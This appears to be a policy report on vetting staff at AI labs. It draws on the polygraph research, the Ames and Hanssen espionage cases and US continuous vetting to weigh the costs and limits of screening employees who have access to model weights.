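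Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether screening works. Ana Montes had already agreed to help Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, but the agency cleared her. Glenn Duffie Shriver, an American whom Chinese intelligence officers paid $70,000, applied to the CIA and hid his contacts with them. He never got the job and went to prison in 2011. The public record does not make clear whether the screening exposed him or investigators already had a tip.

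Most known American spies turned only after they received access, so even a perfect investigation at entry would have cleared them. Entry screening is more likely to catch people who arrive with something to hide, such as a false identity, an undisclosed employer or an existing tie to a foreign government. It may also deter some of them from applying, though nobody has measured how many.

The government's most common ground for refusing access would have done little to keep out the employees in the AI company cases. Nothing public suggests that Ding, Li or Alfozan had serious debts or a criminal record when their employers hired them.

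### What private checks miss

A private investigator can copy much of the process. DCSA's interview prices give a rough idea of the cost, though a private firm could charge more or less. The agency charges $1,139 for a full interview with the applicant and $424 for each interview with someone who knows them. Interviewing the applicant and four people who know them would come to $2,835, or about $940,000 for the 330 people in the example lab's smallest plan.

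A private investigator would still lack the government's intelligence records, so Mei's contact in Singapore could look like an ordinary startup founder even if an agency already knew the contact was linked to a foreign intelligence service.

Applicants would also have less reason to answer the lab's questions truthfully. An applicant who lies to the government risks prison, but one who lies to a private employer usually risks only the job. A trained spy might lie in either case. The threat of prison matters more for someone like Mei, who has an embarrassing but innocent omission to correct. Without that threat, a lab that wants her to correct it would have to find another way to make honesty safe for her.

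## Polygraph tests and the Ames case

If Mei had applied to the CIA, she would also have had to take a polygraph test. Scientists dispute this part of government vetting more than any other. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed both polygraph tests the agency gave him while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

### How a test works

A polygraph records breathing, pulse, blood pressure and sweating through bands around the chest, a cuff on the arm and sensors on the fingers. None of these measures lying directly. People react when they fear that an examiner will catch them in a lie, but also when they are telling the truth and fear that nobody will believe them.

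The examiner usually goes over the questions with the person beforehand. In the most common method, some questions concern the real issue, such as spying. Others are comparison questions about minor misconduct that makes most people uneasy, such as whether they have ever lied to someone who trusted them. In theory, an innocent person reacts more strongly to the comparison questions and a guilty person to those about the real issue. The examiner scores the difference and decides whether the person passed, failed or gave an inconclusive result.

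If someone reacts strongly to a question, the examiner often asks why and then repeats the question. The result can therefore depend on how plausible the person's explanation sounds.

The police can use a polygraph to ask about a known event, such as whether a suspect took a particular file home yesterday. The suspect knows what the truthful answer is. In screening, there is no known event to ask about, so the questions have to be general. If an examiner asked Mei whether she had ever hidden a foreign contact, she might feel guilty about the startup in Singapore even though she had since told the investigator about it. Or she might think of its founder as a friend rather than a "contact" and show no reaction.

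Screening job applicants adds another difficulty, because the employer wants to predict what they will do. Even if a test correctly showed that an applicant had lied about using drugs, it would not show that they would later become a spy.

### The 2003 scientific review

The most thorough review of the evidence is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The council is part of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Its panel found 57 studies good enough for estimating accuracy. All of them concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes. Only four resembled screening, because they followed the incident with general questions. The panel found just one study of real job screening, and it was flawed.

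Mock crimes are a weak guide to how a spy would react, because a volunteer who fails the test loses almost nothing. In studies of real cases, researchers often don't know for certain who was lying, and the examiner may already have seen the other evidence. The panel concluded that both kinds of study probably overstate the test's accuracy.

The panel still found that tests about specific incidents can separate lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection". It expected screening to be less accurate, and concluded that federal agencies should not rely on polygraphs to screen their staff. It also warned that people can deliberately distort their results, and that foreign spies would have the strongest reasons and the most resources to learn how.

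### Why most people who fail are innocent

The panel illustrated the problem with an imaginary group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed a test with an accuracy score of 0.90, which means a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen innocent person 90 percent of the time. The panel thought real polygraph tests were unlikely to be this accurate. An agency can set a low threshold for failing the test, to catch most spies, or a high one, so that fewer innocent people fail.

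| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Spies who fail** | 8 | 2 |
| **Spies who pass** | 2 | 8 |
| **Innocent people who fail** | 1,598 | 39 |
| **Spies as a share of those who fail** | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The results are so poor because of the base rate, the share of the group who are spies. Here it is 0.1 percent. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of spies who fail and *f* the share of innocent people who fail, then the chance that someone who fails is a spy is:

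*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

With the low threshold, *d* is 80 percent and *f* is 16 percent. The fraction is 0.0008 divided by about 0.1606, or 0.5 percent, so the people who fail include one spy for every 200 innocent people. For half of those who fail to be spies, only 0.08 percent of innocent people could fail, a rate 200 times lower.

Suppose the example lab has two spies among its 2,200 sensitive staff and their test results are independent. Nobody knows the real number of spies at any lab. With the low threshold, about 352 of the 2,198 innocent people would fail, and there would be a 64 percent chance that both spies failed. With the high threshold, only about nine innocent people would fail, but there would be a 64 percent chance that both spies passed.

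Even if the lab had no spies, 352 people would fail at the low threshold. A large number of failures would therefore be almost no evidence that the lab had spies.

Clearing those 352 people would also cost the lab about $17.6 million in lost work, assuming that each costs $400,000 a year and does half their normal work during a three-month follow-up. Doctors also screen healthy people with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate test for anyone with a worrying result. The National Research Council pointed out that the polygraph has no such follow-up test. It advised agencies that use polygraphs anyway to treat a failure only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for firing or demoting someone.

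Some innocent people may also fail more often than others. The panel cited evidence that truthful people who are stigmatized or under suspicion can react as liars do. Foreign researchers at an AI lab might face such suspicion and react this way after an arrest like Alfozan's, though the panel knew little about how much stigma or suspicion changes results outside experiments.

### Research since 2003

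Later research has not settled the argument. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, found that the quality of the studies had changed little and that the 2003 conclusions still stood. They also noted that the test's supporters now claim at least 90 percent accuracy.

The supporters' best evidence is *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021), which combined 138 datasets and found a substantial link between test results and whether people were lying. The link was stronger when people had more reason to pass, which suggests that mock-crime studies might understate accuracy rather than overstate it. But Honts and colleagues acknowledged that problems within the polygraph profession make tests less accurate in practice. Handler worked for Converus, which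 sells lie-detection products.

Their analysis covers the kind of test that police use in investigations, so it offers little evidence about screening. Even if screening were 90 percent accurate for both spies and innocent people, about 220 innocent people at the example lab would fail, along with one or two spies.

### How Ames became a spy

Ames joined the CIA in 1962 and became an operations officer, whose job was to recruit and manage foreign sources. He was poor at recruiting and often drank heavily. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) describes how he was once too drunk to answer the police after a traffic accident in Mexico City. He also began a relationship there with Rosario Casas Dupuy, a Colombian diplomat and paid CIA source, and did not report it, although the rules required him to.

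In April 1983, Ames's supervisors in Mexico advised against giving him a job elsewhere in Latin America. Six months later, the CIA put him in charge of a counterintelligence branch that dealt with Soviet operations. The job let him learn the identities of almost all the agency's Soviet sources, and his new managers did not know about his drinking.

By early 1985 Ames was worried about money. His divorce had left him with debts of more than $30,000, and he wanted to start a family with Rosario. On April 16 he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and left an envelope offering information for $50,000. He had a good excuse for being there, because the CIA had approved his meetings with a Soviet diplomat he was supposed to assess as a possible source.

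Ames later said he had planned to do this only once. But on June 13, 1985, he gave the Soviets documents identifying more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources. He had carried several pounds of paper out of CIA headquarters in plastic bags, knowing that guards no longer searched people as they left. He exposed these sources partly because they might have learned about him and warned the CIA. The Soviets executed ten of the agents the CIA lost in this period.

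Moscow paid Ames about $2.5 million in all. Between 1985 and 1993 he spent at least $1.4 million, while his take-home pay came to $336,164. He bought a $540,000 house with cash and drove a Jaguar. He let colleagues believe that Rosario, by then his wife, came from a rich family.

### The 1986 and 1991 tests

Ames took his first polygraph test as a spy in May 1986, before moving to Rome. He had not taken one for ten years. When the examiner asked whether a foreign intelligence service had ever "pitched" him (asked him to work for it), his reaction suggested deception. Ames said he was worried that the Soviets would approach him in Rome. The examiner accepted this, repeated the questions and passed him.

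FBI specialists reviewed Ames's 1986 charts in 1993 and concluded that the examiner had never resolved his reaction to the question about being pitched. They also saw signs of deception in his answers about disclosing secrets. But by then the FBI was investigating him as a suspected spy, which may have influenced how its specialists read the charts.

The second test, in April 1991, should have been harder to pass. A colleague had reported Ames's unexplained wealth in late 1989, and the CIA had ordered a new background investigation. The investigators learned that he lived far beyond his salary and had many unexplained contacts with Soviet officials in Rome. One co-worker said he wouldn't be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy. But the investigators finished on the day of the test, and nobody gave their findings to the examiner.

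Ames again showed signs of deception, this time about hiding contacts with foreigners. The examiner stopped the test after several hours and told him to come back. Four days later Ames took the test with a different examiner and passed. The first examiner wrote in the file that Ames was probably not a spy, but that his unexplained money left some doubt.

Ames said he had used no special technique. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had simply advised him to relax. He had also prepared a notarized letter that made the money for his house look like a gift from his mother-in-law, in case he was asked about it, but the question never came up.

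### The slow mole hunt

By late 1985 the CIA knew that it was losing its Soviet sources. It first blamed Edward Lee Howard, a former employee who had fled to the Soviet Union, but Howard had known nothing about many of them. In October 1986 the agency assigned four people to find out what had happened. They studied the lost cases without listing everyone who could have betrayed the sources.

Other explanations for the loss of Soviet sources kept distracting investigators. They spent months on a false lead that a Marine guard had let the KGB into the US embassy in Moscow. The KGB also planted stories that the sources had been caught through their own mistakes.

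The first serious lead about Ames also stalled. One CIA investigator handled nearly all such leads. In January 1990 he learned of three large cash transactions by Ames, but then left for a two-month training course with nobody to replace him, and his managers afterward assigned him to other cases. He had already spent much of a year investigating another officer, who had trouble with polygraph tests and lived beyond his salary. The extra money turned out to come from his spouse's inheritance. The example lab would have to resolve hundreds of such false suspicions if it screened with a low threshold.

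When the investigator resumed the inquiry into Ames, the CIA waited for Ames's next routine polygraph to avoid alerting him. Ames passed, and the investigators treated the result and the background check as "a clean bill of health". An inaccurate report from Colombia on his in-laws' wealth reassured them further, and they put the inquiry on hold.

The search that eventually caught Ames began at about the same time. In 1991 the CIA and FBI formed a joint team, which listed 198 employees who had known about the lost cases and chose 29 of them, including Ames, for closer attention. In 1992 the team obtained his bank records and compared them with the dates of his meetings with the Soviet diplomat in 1985 and 1986. He had often deposited large amounts of cash soon after a meeting.

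The FBI opened a full investigation of Ames in 1993. It tapped his phone, searched his trash and found a torn note about a secret meeting in Bogotá. On his home computer it found records of his dealings with Moscow. Agents arrested him on February 21, 1994, shortly before he was due to travel to Moscow on CIA business. He pleaded guilty and received a life sentence, and Rosario received 63 months for helping him. Ames died in prison in January 2026 at 84, according to the Associated Press' *CIA turncoat Aldrich Ames, who sold U.S. secrets to the Soviets, dies* (2026).

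### What the official reports blamed

Both official reports put most of the blame on managers. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence described an agency that tolerated serious misconduct and could not accept that one of its own officers might be a spy. Ames never received an official reprimand in 31 years. The CIA Inspector General found that the agency had assigned too few people to the mole hunt and had delayed his discovery by at least two years by failing to finish the financial inquiry.

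The inspector general recommended holding 23 current and former officials accountable. The CIA's director, James Woolsey, sent letters of reprimand to 11 people and fired nobody, a response the committee called seriously inadequate.

The reports disagreed about Ames's polygraph tests. The CIA Inspector General thought the main failure was in sharing information, and both of the 1991 examiners said they might have tested Ames differently if they had known about his finances. Several current and former examiners called the tests invalid because those who tested Ames had been too friendly to make him fear getting caught. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that if Ames had passed just by staying calm and cooperative, better preparation would not be enough and the CIA should rely much less on polygraph results.

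The committee's conclusion is more persuasive. An examiner who knew about the money could have asked better questions, but so could an ordinary interviewer. The explanation about friendliness is also hard to disprove, because supporters of the polygraph can blame the examiner whenever a spy passes.

Ames's drinking is easy to overrate as a warning sign. The inspector general noted that alcohol abuse cannot predict spying, because many people drink too much and very few of them become spies. The same base-rate problem undermines the polygraph. His drinking was still a good reason to keep him away from the agency's most sensitive secrets, whether or not he was a spy.

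A polygraph could do better on the joint team's shorter list. If one of the 29 people was a spy, a test with the low threshold would on average flag four or five innocent people, and someone who failed would have about a 15 percent chance of being the spy. That is 30 times the chance in the panel's group of 10,000. But the improvement comes from narrowing the list first, and the spy might still pass.

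### Deterrence and admissions

Supporters of polygraph screening argue that it is useful even if the machine is often wrong. Someone who expects a test may decide not to spy or not to apply for the job, and someone taking one may confess. Counterintelligence officials told the National Academies panel that they particularly valued the polygraph when they had no direct evidence. Based on field reports and indirect scientific evidence, the panel agreed that screening probably has some value in deterring people and eliciting admissions.

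Ames said after his arrest that he might not have started spying if he had known he would face a polygraph test the following year. This is weak evidence that the tests deter spying, because he was explaining his own conduct, but it is consistent with the CIA's record. The agency was far behind on its five-year tests, and he had little reason to expect one. The Senate committee recommended random tests with little or no notice.

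In 1983 Howard admitted to serious problems during a polygraph examination, and the CIA fired him before he could take up a post in Moscow. But he had already learned about operations there. He grew bitter about losing his job and sold what he knew to the KGB. A lab that dismissed a researcher over an admission would have the same difficulty, because the researcher would still know the lab's methods.

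Other cases provide little evidence for or against polygraph testing. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, never took a polygraph test, and Edward Snowden passed his.

Admissions are also a poor measure of success, because an agency can count confessions to old drug use or careless handling of documents even if no spy ever confesses. These benefits depend on people believing that the test works. The National Research Council warned that security officials may believe it too and relax other checks, as the CIA's investigators did when Ames passed in 1991.

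### The Energy Department's program

The Energy Department, which owns the US nuclear weapons laboratories, began polygraph screening of many scientists after officials suspected Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, of spying for China. According to *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2003), the department planned in March 1999 to test about 800 employees. Congress expanded the program to 13,000 people that October and to about 20,000 the following year.

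Many scientists objected. At public hearings in September 1999, staff from the Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories argued that the tests had no sound scientific basis and that a false result could ruin a career. They also warned that talented people would leave or refuse to join. Alan Zelicoff, a physician and physicist at Sandia, became one of the program's best-known critics. It is unclear how many people left because of the tests.

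The National Research Council warned that agencies might have to stall or sacrifice the careers of many loyal employees for a better chance of finding one spy. At the low threshold in its example, about 3,200 of the 20,000 people would have failed. The department avoided this by running its tests so that very few people failed. The panel said such a program might deter some people but would miss most spies who did not confess.

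The department at first proposed to keep its program despite the review, then said in September 2003 that it would test far fewer people. In October 2006 it stopped giving polygraphs to applicants and staff unless it had a specific concern, as Cumming (2007) reported in an update for Congress.

AI labs would probably meet similar resistance. Their researchers also know enough statistics to see the problem with the test, and they can find well-paid work elsewhere more easily than a nuclear weapons designer can.

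### What the law allows a lab to do

A lab could not copy the original Energy Department program, even if its staff agreed. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers to require, request or suggest that an applicant or employee take a lie-detector test. They also may not ask about the results of earlier tests, so a lab that recruits from the CIA cannot ask applicants whether they passed the agency's polygraph. Employees can sue over violations, and the Labor Department can fine the employer.

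One exemption could help a lab after a theft. A company may ask an employee to take a polygraph test as part of an investigation into a specific loss, including industrial espionage. It must meet several conditions:

- The employee had access to the property under investigation.
- The company has a reasonable suspicion that this employee was involved.
- It gives the employee a written statement of the incident and the grounds for suspicion at least 48 hours before the test, not counting weekends and holidays.

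The employee can refuse or stop the test at any time. The company may not fire or discipline anyone over a refusal or a failed test unless it has other evidence. Access alone is normally not enough for reasonable suspicion, so a lab whose weights were stolen could not test all 200 of its custodians.

OpenAI might have met these conditions with Alfozan after its camera recorded him looking behind the television. But by then it had much better evidence than a polygraph could provide, and the 48-hour notice would have warned him.

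California law also bars employers from making a polygraph test a condition of getting or keeping a job. Employers must tell people about this protection in writing before asking them to take one.

Other exemptions cover private security firms and companies that handle controlled drugs. A firm that supplies guards to a lab might be able to test applicants for those jobs if the site is important enough to national security, but the lab could not use this exemption to test its researchers.

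The act does not apply to government employers, and it lets defense and intelligence agencies test contractors' employees who work for them. If 60 of the example lab's staff worked under a classified contract with such an agency, the agency could require them to take a polygraph test. Staff who work only on the lab's commercial models would probably fall outside this exemption, so a lab that wanted the government to test them would need Congress to change the law.

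Even without a polygraph, a lab interviewer can ask a weight custodian the question the CIA never asked Ames, about unexplained wealth or foreign income, and request documents to support the answer. Ames had his notarized letter ready, so the lab would also have to check the documents with someone other than the employee.

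## Checking staff after they are hired, and the Hanssen case

An interview with a new employee can't detect a decision the employee will make ten years later, so the government keeps checking people after it clears them. For decades it repeated the background investigation every few years, but it has now largely replaced those repeats with automated searches of records. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off for more than 20 years under the old system, and the FBI reinvestigated him once.

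### When and why Americans have spied

The best public data come from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the Pentagon set up in 1986 after a Navy radioman, John Walker, was found to have sold codes to Moscow for years. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, studied 150 people for the center. They found that very few people seek access to secrets in order to spy, and advised the government to put more effort into rechecking experienced staff. They also found that at least six people were screened and kept their clearances while they were spying.

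Kendall Myers is one of the exceptions. Cuban intelligence recruited him and his wife in the late 1970s and told him to find a job in Washington with access to secrets. He became a State Department analyst with a Top Secret clearance, and the couple spied for Cuba for 30 years.

In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Herbig (2017) extended the data to 209 people and grouped them by when they began spying. The percentages for volunteering and payment exclude people for whom the answer is unknown.

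| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| **Volunteered** | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| **Main motive: money** | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| **Main motive: divided loyalties** | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| **Main motive: resentment, usually about work** | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| **Received no payment** | 35% | 60% | 68% |
| **Spied for five years or more** | 37% | 26% | 18% |
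| **Had no clearance when they began** | 18% | 28% | 43% |

"Divided loyalties" means putting another country or a cause ahead of the United States. Since 1990 this motive for spying has been almost as common as money. Recent spies have also been older, and half were at least 40 when they began. For someone hired in their twenties, the entry check would be badly out of date by that age.

Over the whole period, about 58 percent of the spies volunteered. A lab that trains its staff to report suspicious approaches would miss many potential spies, because they make the approach themselves.

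Herbig relied mostly on press accounts and other public sources, so these figures leave out spies who were never caught and cases the government kept secret. All 209 people were US citizens, which makes the study a poor guide to a lab where non-citizens hold 40 percent of the sensitive posts. The recent group also includes more people who leaked to the press or broke export laws, which partly explains why fewer of its members had clearances.

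### From periodic checks to continuous vetting

Under the old rules, the government reinvestigated people with Top Secret clearances about every five years and people with Secret clearances every ten. Unless someone reported it, a problem that arose at a random point in the cycle would go unnoticed for an average of two and a half years at Top Secret and five years at Secret. Backlogs made the wait longer. Officials came to consider these gaps too long given rapid digital change, financial instability and foreign espionage, according to Biometric Update's *Pentagon's background check overhaul drags into second decade* (2025).

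The replacement is continuous vetting, part of a wider reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0. It works in four steps:

1. Software compares each enrolled person with criminal, terrorism, credit and foreign-travel records, public records such as bankruptcies, and reports of suspicious transactions that banks file with the Treasury.
2. A new and potentially serious record, such as an arrest or a large unpaid debt, triggers an alert.
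3. An analyst checks that the record belongs to the right person and that the government doesn't already know about it.
4. If the concern is real, investigators gather the facts and an adjudicator applies the same 13 guidelines as for a new applicant.

An analyst can now learn of an arrest within days or weeks. The improvement is largest for people with Secret clearances, who used to go ten years between checks. In May 2026 DCSA announced that it would no longer require periodic reinvestigations of contractors' cleared staff.

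About 948,000 contractor employees are enrolled, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site covering federal agencies. That is roughly a quarter of the total, which implies about 3.8 million people in all. Enrollment is a poor measure of success because it doesn't show how many alerts were serious or how many led the government to restrict someone's access.

Faster detection also doesn't guarantee a faster decision. Unresolved alerts have stopped some contractor employees from moving to new jobs or programs, and DCSA has had trouble reaching some of the people concerned. Industry has asked the agency how long reviews should take and wants company security officers to help resolve the alerts.

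The National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), the computer system meant to support all this, is delayed. The Pentagon began developing it in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. It paused the work in 2024 to change its approach, and GAO (2026) told Congress that earlier cost estimates and schedules had been unreliable. GAO has since found that the program still lacks a reliable schedule, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Warns of Ongoing Schedule Gaps in NBIS Personnel Vetting Program*. The delay has not stopped continuous vetting, which runs partly on older systems.

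### Hanssen's three periods of spying

The fullest public account of the Hanssen case is *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 after four years as a Chicago police officer, and his entry investigation gave no sign that he was likely to spy. Colleagues knew him as an anti-Communist father of six who went to Mass every day. He did not drink heavily, gamble or show off his money.

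Hanssen first offered his services to Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, in November 1979, eight months after he moved to a counterintelligence squad in New York. He received at least $21,000 and exposed a longtime FBI source inside the GRU. In 1981 his wife found him in their basement reading a message from the GRU. Hanssen said he then confessed to a priest, broke off contact with the GRU and gave money to charity.

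In October 1985 Hanssen wrote anonymously to the KGB. Within two months he had identified the FBI's most important Soviet sources, including the KGB officers Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames had already betrayed both men, and the Soviets executed them. Over the next six years Hanssen passed on thousands of pages of secrets, including US strategy for nuclear war, for at least $500,000 in cash and three diamonds. He stopped in December 1991, when the Soviet Union was collapsing and the FBI and CIA were starting a new search for spies.

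In 1993, Hanssen approached a GRU officer in a parking garage and said he was an FBI agent. The officer turned him away, and Russia protested to the US government, apparently because it thought the approach was an official trick. The FBI opened an investigation but failed to identify Hanssen, who followed its progress on the bureau's computers.

Hanssen returned to spying in 1999, when he was struggling with credit card debt, loans and school fees. He wanted to get about $100,000 from the Russians. By then he was the FBI's representative at the State Department, where he had a few hours of work a day and no supervision. He took most of the secrets he now sold from the FBI's electronic case files.

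*A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002) reports that Hanssen handed over about 6,000 pages and 26 computer disks in all. William Webster, a former director of the FBI and the CIA, led the Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs, which wrote the report.

### The checks the FBI skipped

Hanssen never took a polygraph test or filled out a detailed financial disclosure form. After Ames's arrest in 1994, managers in the FBI's National Security Division asked for random polygraph tests. Senior leaders refused, largely because they feared that innocent people would fail. Their concern was reasonable, but they did little to strengthen other checks.

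Hanssen's only reinvestigation came in 1996, 20 years after he joined the FBI. The main investigators could not see his personnel file, security file or credit reports. They did not interview him and mostly spoke to references he had chosen. Their job was to collect information without analyzing it, and nobody resolved the warning signs they turned up. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that such superficial reinvestigations were typical at the FBI.

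Hanssen also searched the case files for his own name, his address and the places where he left packages for the Russians. The system could record such searches, but the FBI reviewed the records only when it already suspected someone. The Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs concluded that routine audits would surely have flagged him.

The FBI had several other chances to look at him more closely:

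- In the late 1980s he revealed sensitive information to a Soviet defector. Colleagues tried informally to limit what he saw, but nobody recorded the breach or formally restricted his access.
- In 1990 his brother-in-law Mark Wauck, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor about $5,000 in unexplained cash at Hanssen's home. The supervisor dismissed the concern.
- In the early 1990s Hanssen broke into colleagues' computers and then reported it himself as a demonstration of poor security. His managers believed him.
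- While he was at the State Department, technicians found password-breaking software on his computer. He said he needed it to install a color printer, and the FBI did not discipline him.
- In 1997 Earl Pitts, an FBI agent convicted of spying, mentioned Hanssen's computer break-in to FBI interviewers. They did not follow up, because the bureau already knew about it.

Each incident had a possible innocent explanation, and people who knew about one of them could not easily find out about the others. The FBI had no central office that collected such reports. Even so, the security breaches were a good reason to take away Hanssen's access, whether or not anyone thought he was a spy.

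### Brian Kelley and the Russian file

After Ames's arrest, the FBI knew that his spying could not account for all of its losses. It decided early on that the remaining spy worked at the CIA, despite information suggesting that he might be in the FBI. During that search, it never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees.

The FBI's main suspect was Brian Kelley, a CIA counterintelligence officer who had worked on the case of Felix Bloch, a State Department official suspected of spying. Someone had warned the Soviets about that investigation. Kelley had access to it, but so did Hanssen, who had given the warning.

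Investigators interpreted innocent facts about Kelley as evidence against him. They mistook a map of his jogging routes for a map of places to leave secret packages. When an undercover agent posing as a foreign contact came to his door and offered him an escape plan, Kelley reported the visit. He also passed a polygraph test. The FBI still interrogated him in 1999 and questioned his family members, and the CIA put him on leave for well over a year.

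The FBI sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that presented the CIA suspect as a major Russian spy, and the FBI asked whether prosecutors could charge him. The report omitted the serious doubts of several senior FBI managers. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General considered the initial choice of suspect understandable, given what the FBI knew, but blamed the investigators for sticking with him after years of searching produced no conclusive evidence.

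In 1999 Hanssen came across the investigation in the FBI's files. Within a day he had found the suspect's name, and he decided to warn the Russians.

The FBI identified Hanssen in late 2000 by buying part of the KGB's file on its anonymous source. It reportedly paid a former Russian intelligence officer about $7 million. The file included a recording of a 1986 phone call, and agents who expected to hear Kelley recognized Hanssen's voice. A plastic bag that came with the file had Hanssen's fingerprints on it.

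The FBI moved Hanssen back to headquarters to watch him and arrested him on February 18, 2001, two months before he had to retire. He pleaded guilty and received a life sentence. The FBI cleared Kelley, who returned to work at the CIA.

An employer that finds evidence of a spy should keep looking at everyone who had access, including its own security staff. Kelley's case also shows how much harm a false suspicion can do when investigators treat a passed test or a lack of evidence as proof that the suspect is a skilled spy.

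### What continuous vetting would have caught

Today's automated checks would probably have missed Hanssen's first two years of spying. He had no arrests, and $21,000 in cash is easy to spend without leaving a record.

The checks would have had a better chance in the late 1980s, when Hanssen put large amounts of KGB cash into a savings account in his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and they can report smaller ones that look suspicious. An alert would have depended on how much he deposited at a time and whether the bank noticed a pattern. The checks would not have found the cash he kept in a gym bag in his closet, which sometimes reached $100,000.

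Hanssen's debts in the 1990s would have appeared on a credit report. But many families with six children borrow heavily, and his mother gave him more than $94,000 in the middle of the decade, which helped him keep up with his payments. If he paid on time, his debts might not have triggered an alert. Even a prompt alert in the late 1990s would have come after he had done most of the damage.

Hanssen told the commission's investigators that only a complete examination of his finances and bank deposits could have exposed him, according to Fox News. He also told the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General that meaningful financial disclosure would have deterred him more than any other measure. A convicted spy's account of what would have stopped him is weak evidence, but it fits how he handled the money.

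A disclosure form would have worked only if someone had checked it against bank records. Hanssen explained his spending with stories about family wealth and good investments, much as Ames explained his house and car.

The clearest warnings about Hanssen were the searches for his name, the break-ins and his brother-in-law's report, all of them inside the FBI. Continuous vetting would have missed them all because it searches records held outside the agency.

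### Why the checks miss loyalty and recruitment

The automated checks cover some motives much better than others. Lenders and courts create a record when someone stops paying a debt or gets arrested, but nobody does when an employee changes their political views or befriends someone who works for a foreign government.

Herbig and Wiskoff counted how many of their 150 spies had problems of the kind that adjudicators look for:

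| Problem | Share of spies |
|---|---|
| Close ties to people or businesses abroad | 44% |
| Debts that made them willing to sell secrets | 39% |
| Illegal drug use | 27% |
| Heavy drinking | 27% |
| Allegiance to another country or cause | 20% |
| Spending beyond their known income | 18% |
| Crimes against people or property | 7% |

These are minimum figures, since reporters don't mention every debt or drinking problem. Debt was common enough to be worth checking, but few of the spies had committed the ordinary crimes that lead to an arrest. Herbig and Wiskoff warned that none of these problems can predict spying by itself.

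Benjamin Bishop was a spy who gave such checks little to find. He was a 59-year-old defense contractor in Hawaii with a TS/SCI clearance when he began a relationship with a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student in 2011. He gave her secrets about nuclear war plans and missile defense, and his lawyer said he did it for love. The rules required him to report the relationship, but he hid it by changing her name on the form to a man's.

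Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, hoped for a well-paid consulting job after leaving the government. Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman who secretly worked with a Chinese official, offered him a future partnership in a defense firm. Kuo also paid for trips to Las Vegas and put cash in Bergersen's shirt pocket. Bergersen believed the information he gave Kuo was going to Taiwan. AI researchers often receive attractive job offers, so a similar approach would be hard to tell from ordinary recruiting.

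The FBI found Kuo through an address book in another suspected spy's home. According to Herbig, surveillance and tips account for roughly three-fifths of detections of American spies where the method is publicly known. A lab can do little surveillance outside work, so it depends heavily on tips from its staff and warnings from the government.

### The records a lab can use

A lab could buy a similar monitoring service from a screening company, but it would get fewer kinds of records. The table compares the government's checks with what a lab in California could lawfully obtain.

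| Record | Government | Lab in California |
|---|---|---|
| **Criminal** | FBI, state and local records | Court records; generally no use of arrests without a conviction, unless the case is pending |
| **Credit** | Credit reports | Credit reports for certain jobs, including those with access to trade secrets |
| **Bank activity** | Banks' reports of suspicious transactions | Only what employees choose to disclose |
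| **Foreign travel** | Government travel records | Only what employees report |
| **Terrorism** | Government databases | Public sanctions lists |
| **Public records** | Bankruptcies, lawsuits and similar records | Mostly the same |

The lab could not get the bank reports that might have exposed Hanssen, because federal law keeps them confidential. It could ask its 200 weight custodians for annual financial statements, but it would have no independent way to find an account that someone left out.

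Consumer-report law may also limit how often a lab can check its staff. Many employers get permission once for repeated checks throughout a person's employment, but California's law appears to require new notice and permission for each report. That would make it hard to use a service that searches every day, so a lab there might have to run scheduled checks instead, perhaps once or twice a year.

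A lab can search public records such as company registries, which might have revealed Ding's firm, as well as patents, research papers and public announcements, including those in other languages. These searches should cover all staff in sensitive posts, because checking only people of Chinese origin would risk illegal discrimination and miss everyone else.

### Alerts at the example lab

The government's enrollment figures don't include an alert rate, so an estimate for the example lab has to use an assumed one. The table uses three possible rates, given in alerts per 100 people a year.

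| Group monitored | 2 per 100 | 5 per 100 | 10 per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **330 people who get deep vetting** | 7 | 17 | 33 |
| **2,200 people in sensitive posts** | 44 | 110 | 220 |
| **All 5,000 staff** | 100 | 250 | 500 |

The number of alerts could be near the low end, since lab staff are well paid and the lab can't see all the records that the government can. Foreign staff with short credit histories could push it up by causing more mistaken matches. At five hours each, reviewing even 500 alerts a year would take 2,500 hours, a little more than one full-time job. Monitoring would thus take much less staff time than repeating investigations or following up hundreds of failed polygraph tests.

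Very few of the alerts would concern spying. Herbig's data include 37 people who held a clearance when they began spying between 1990 and 2015, or about 1.4 a year. Among roughly 2.9 million people with access to classified information, that is about one known new spy a year for every two million. At that rate, the 2,200 people in the example lab's sensitive posts would include one new spy about every 900 years.

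The real rate at an AI lab could be far higher, because the figure leaves out undetected spies and because foreign governments may target labs more intensively. But even if it were 100 times higher, the lab would get one new spy about every nine years. At five alerts per 100 people, its reviewers would handle around 1,000 alerts in that time, and the spy might not have caused any of them.

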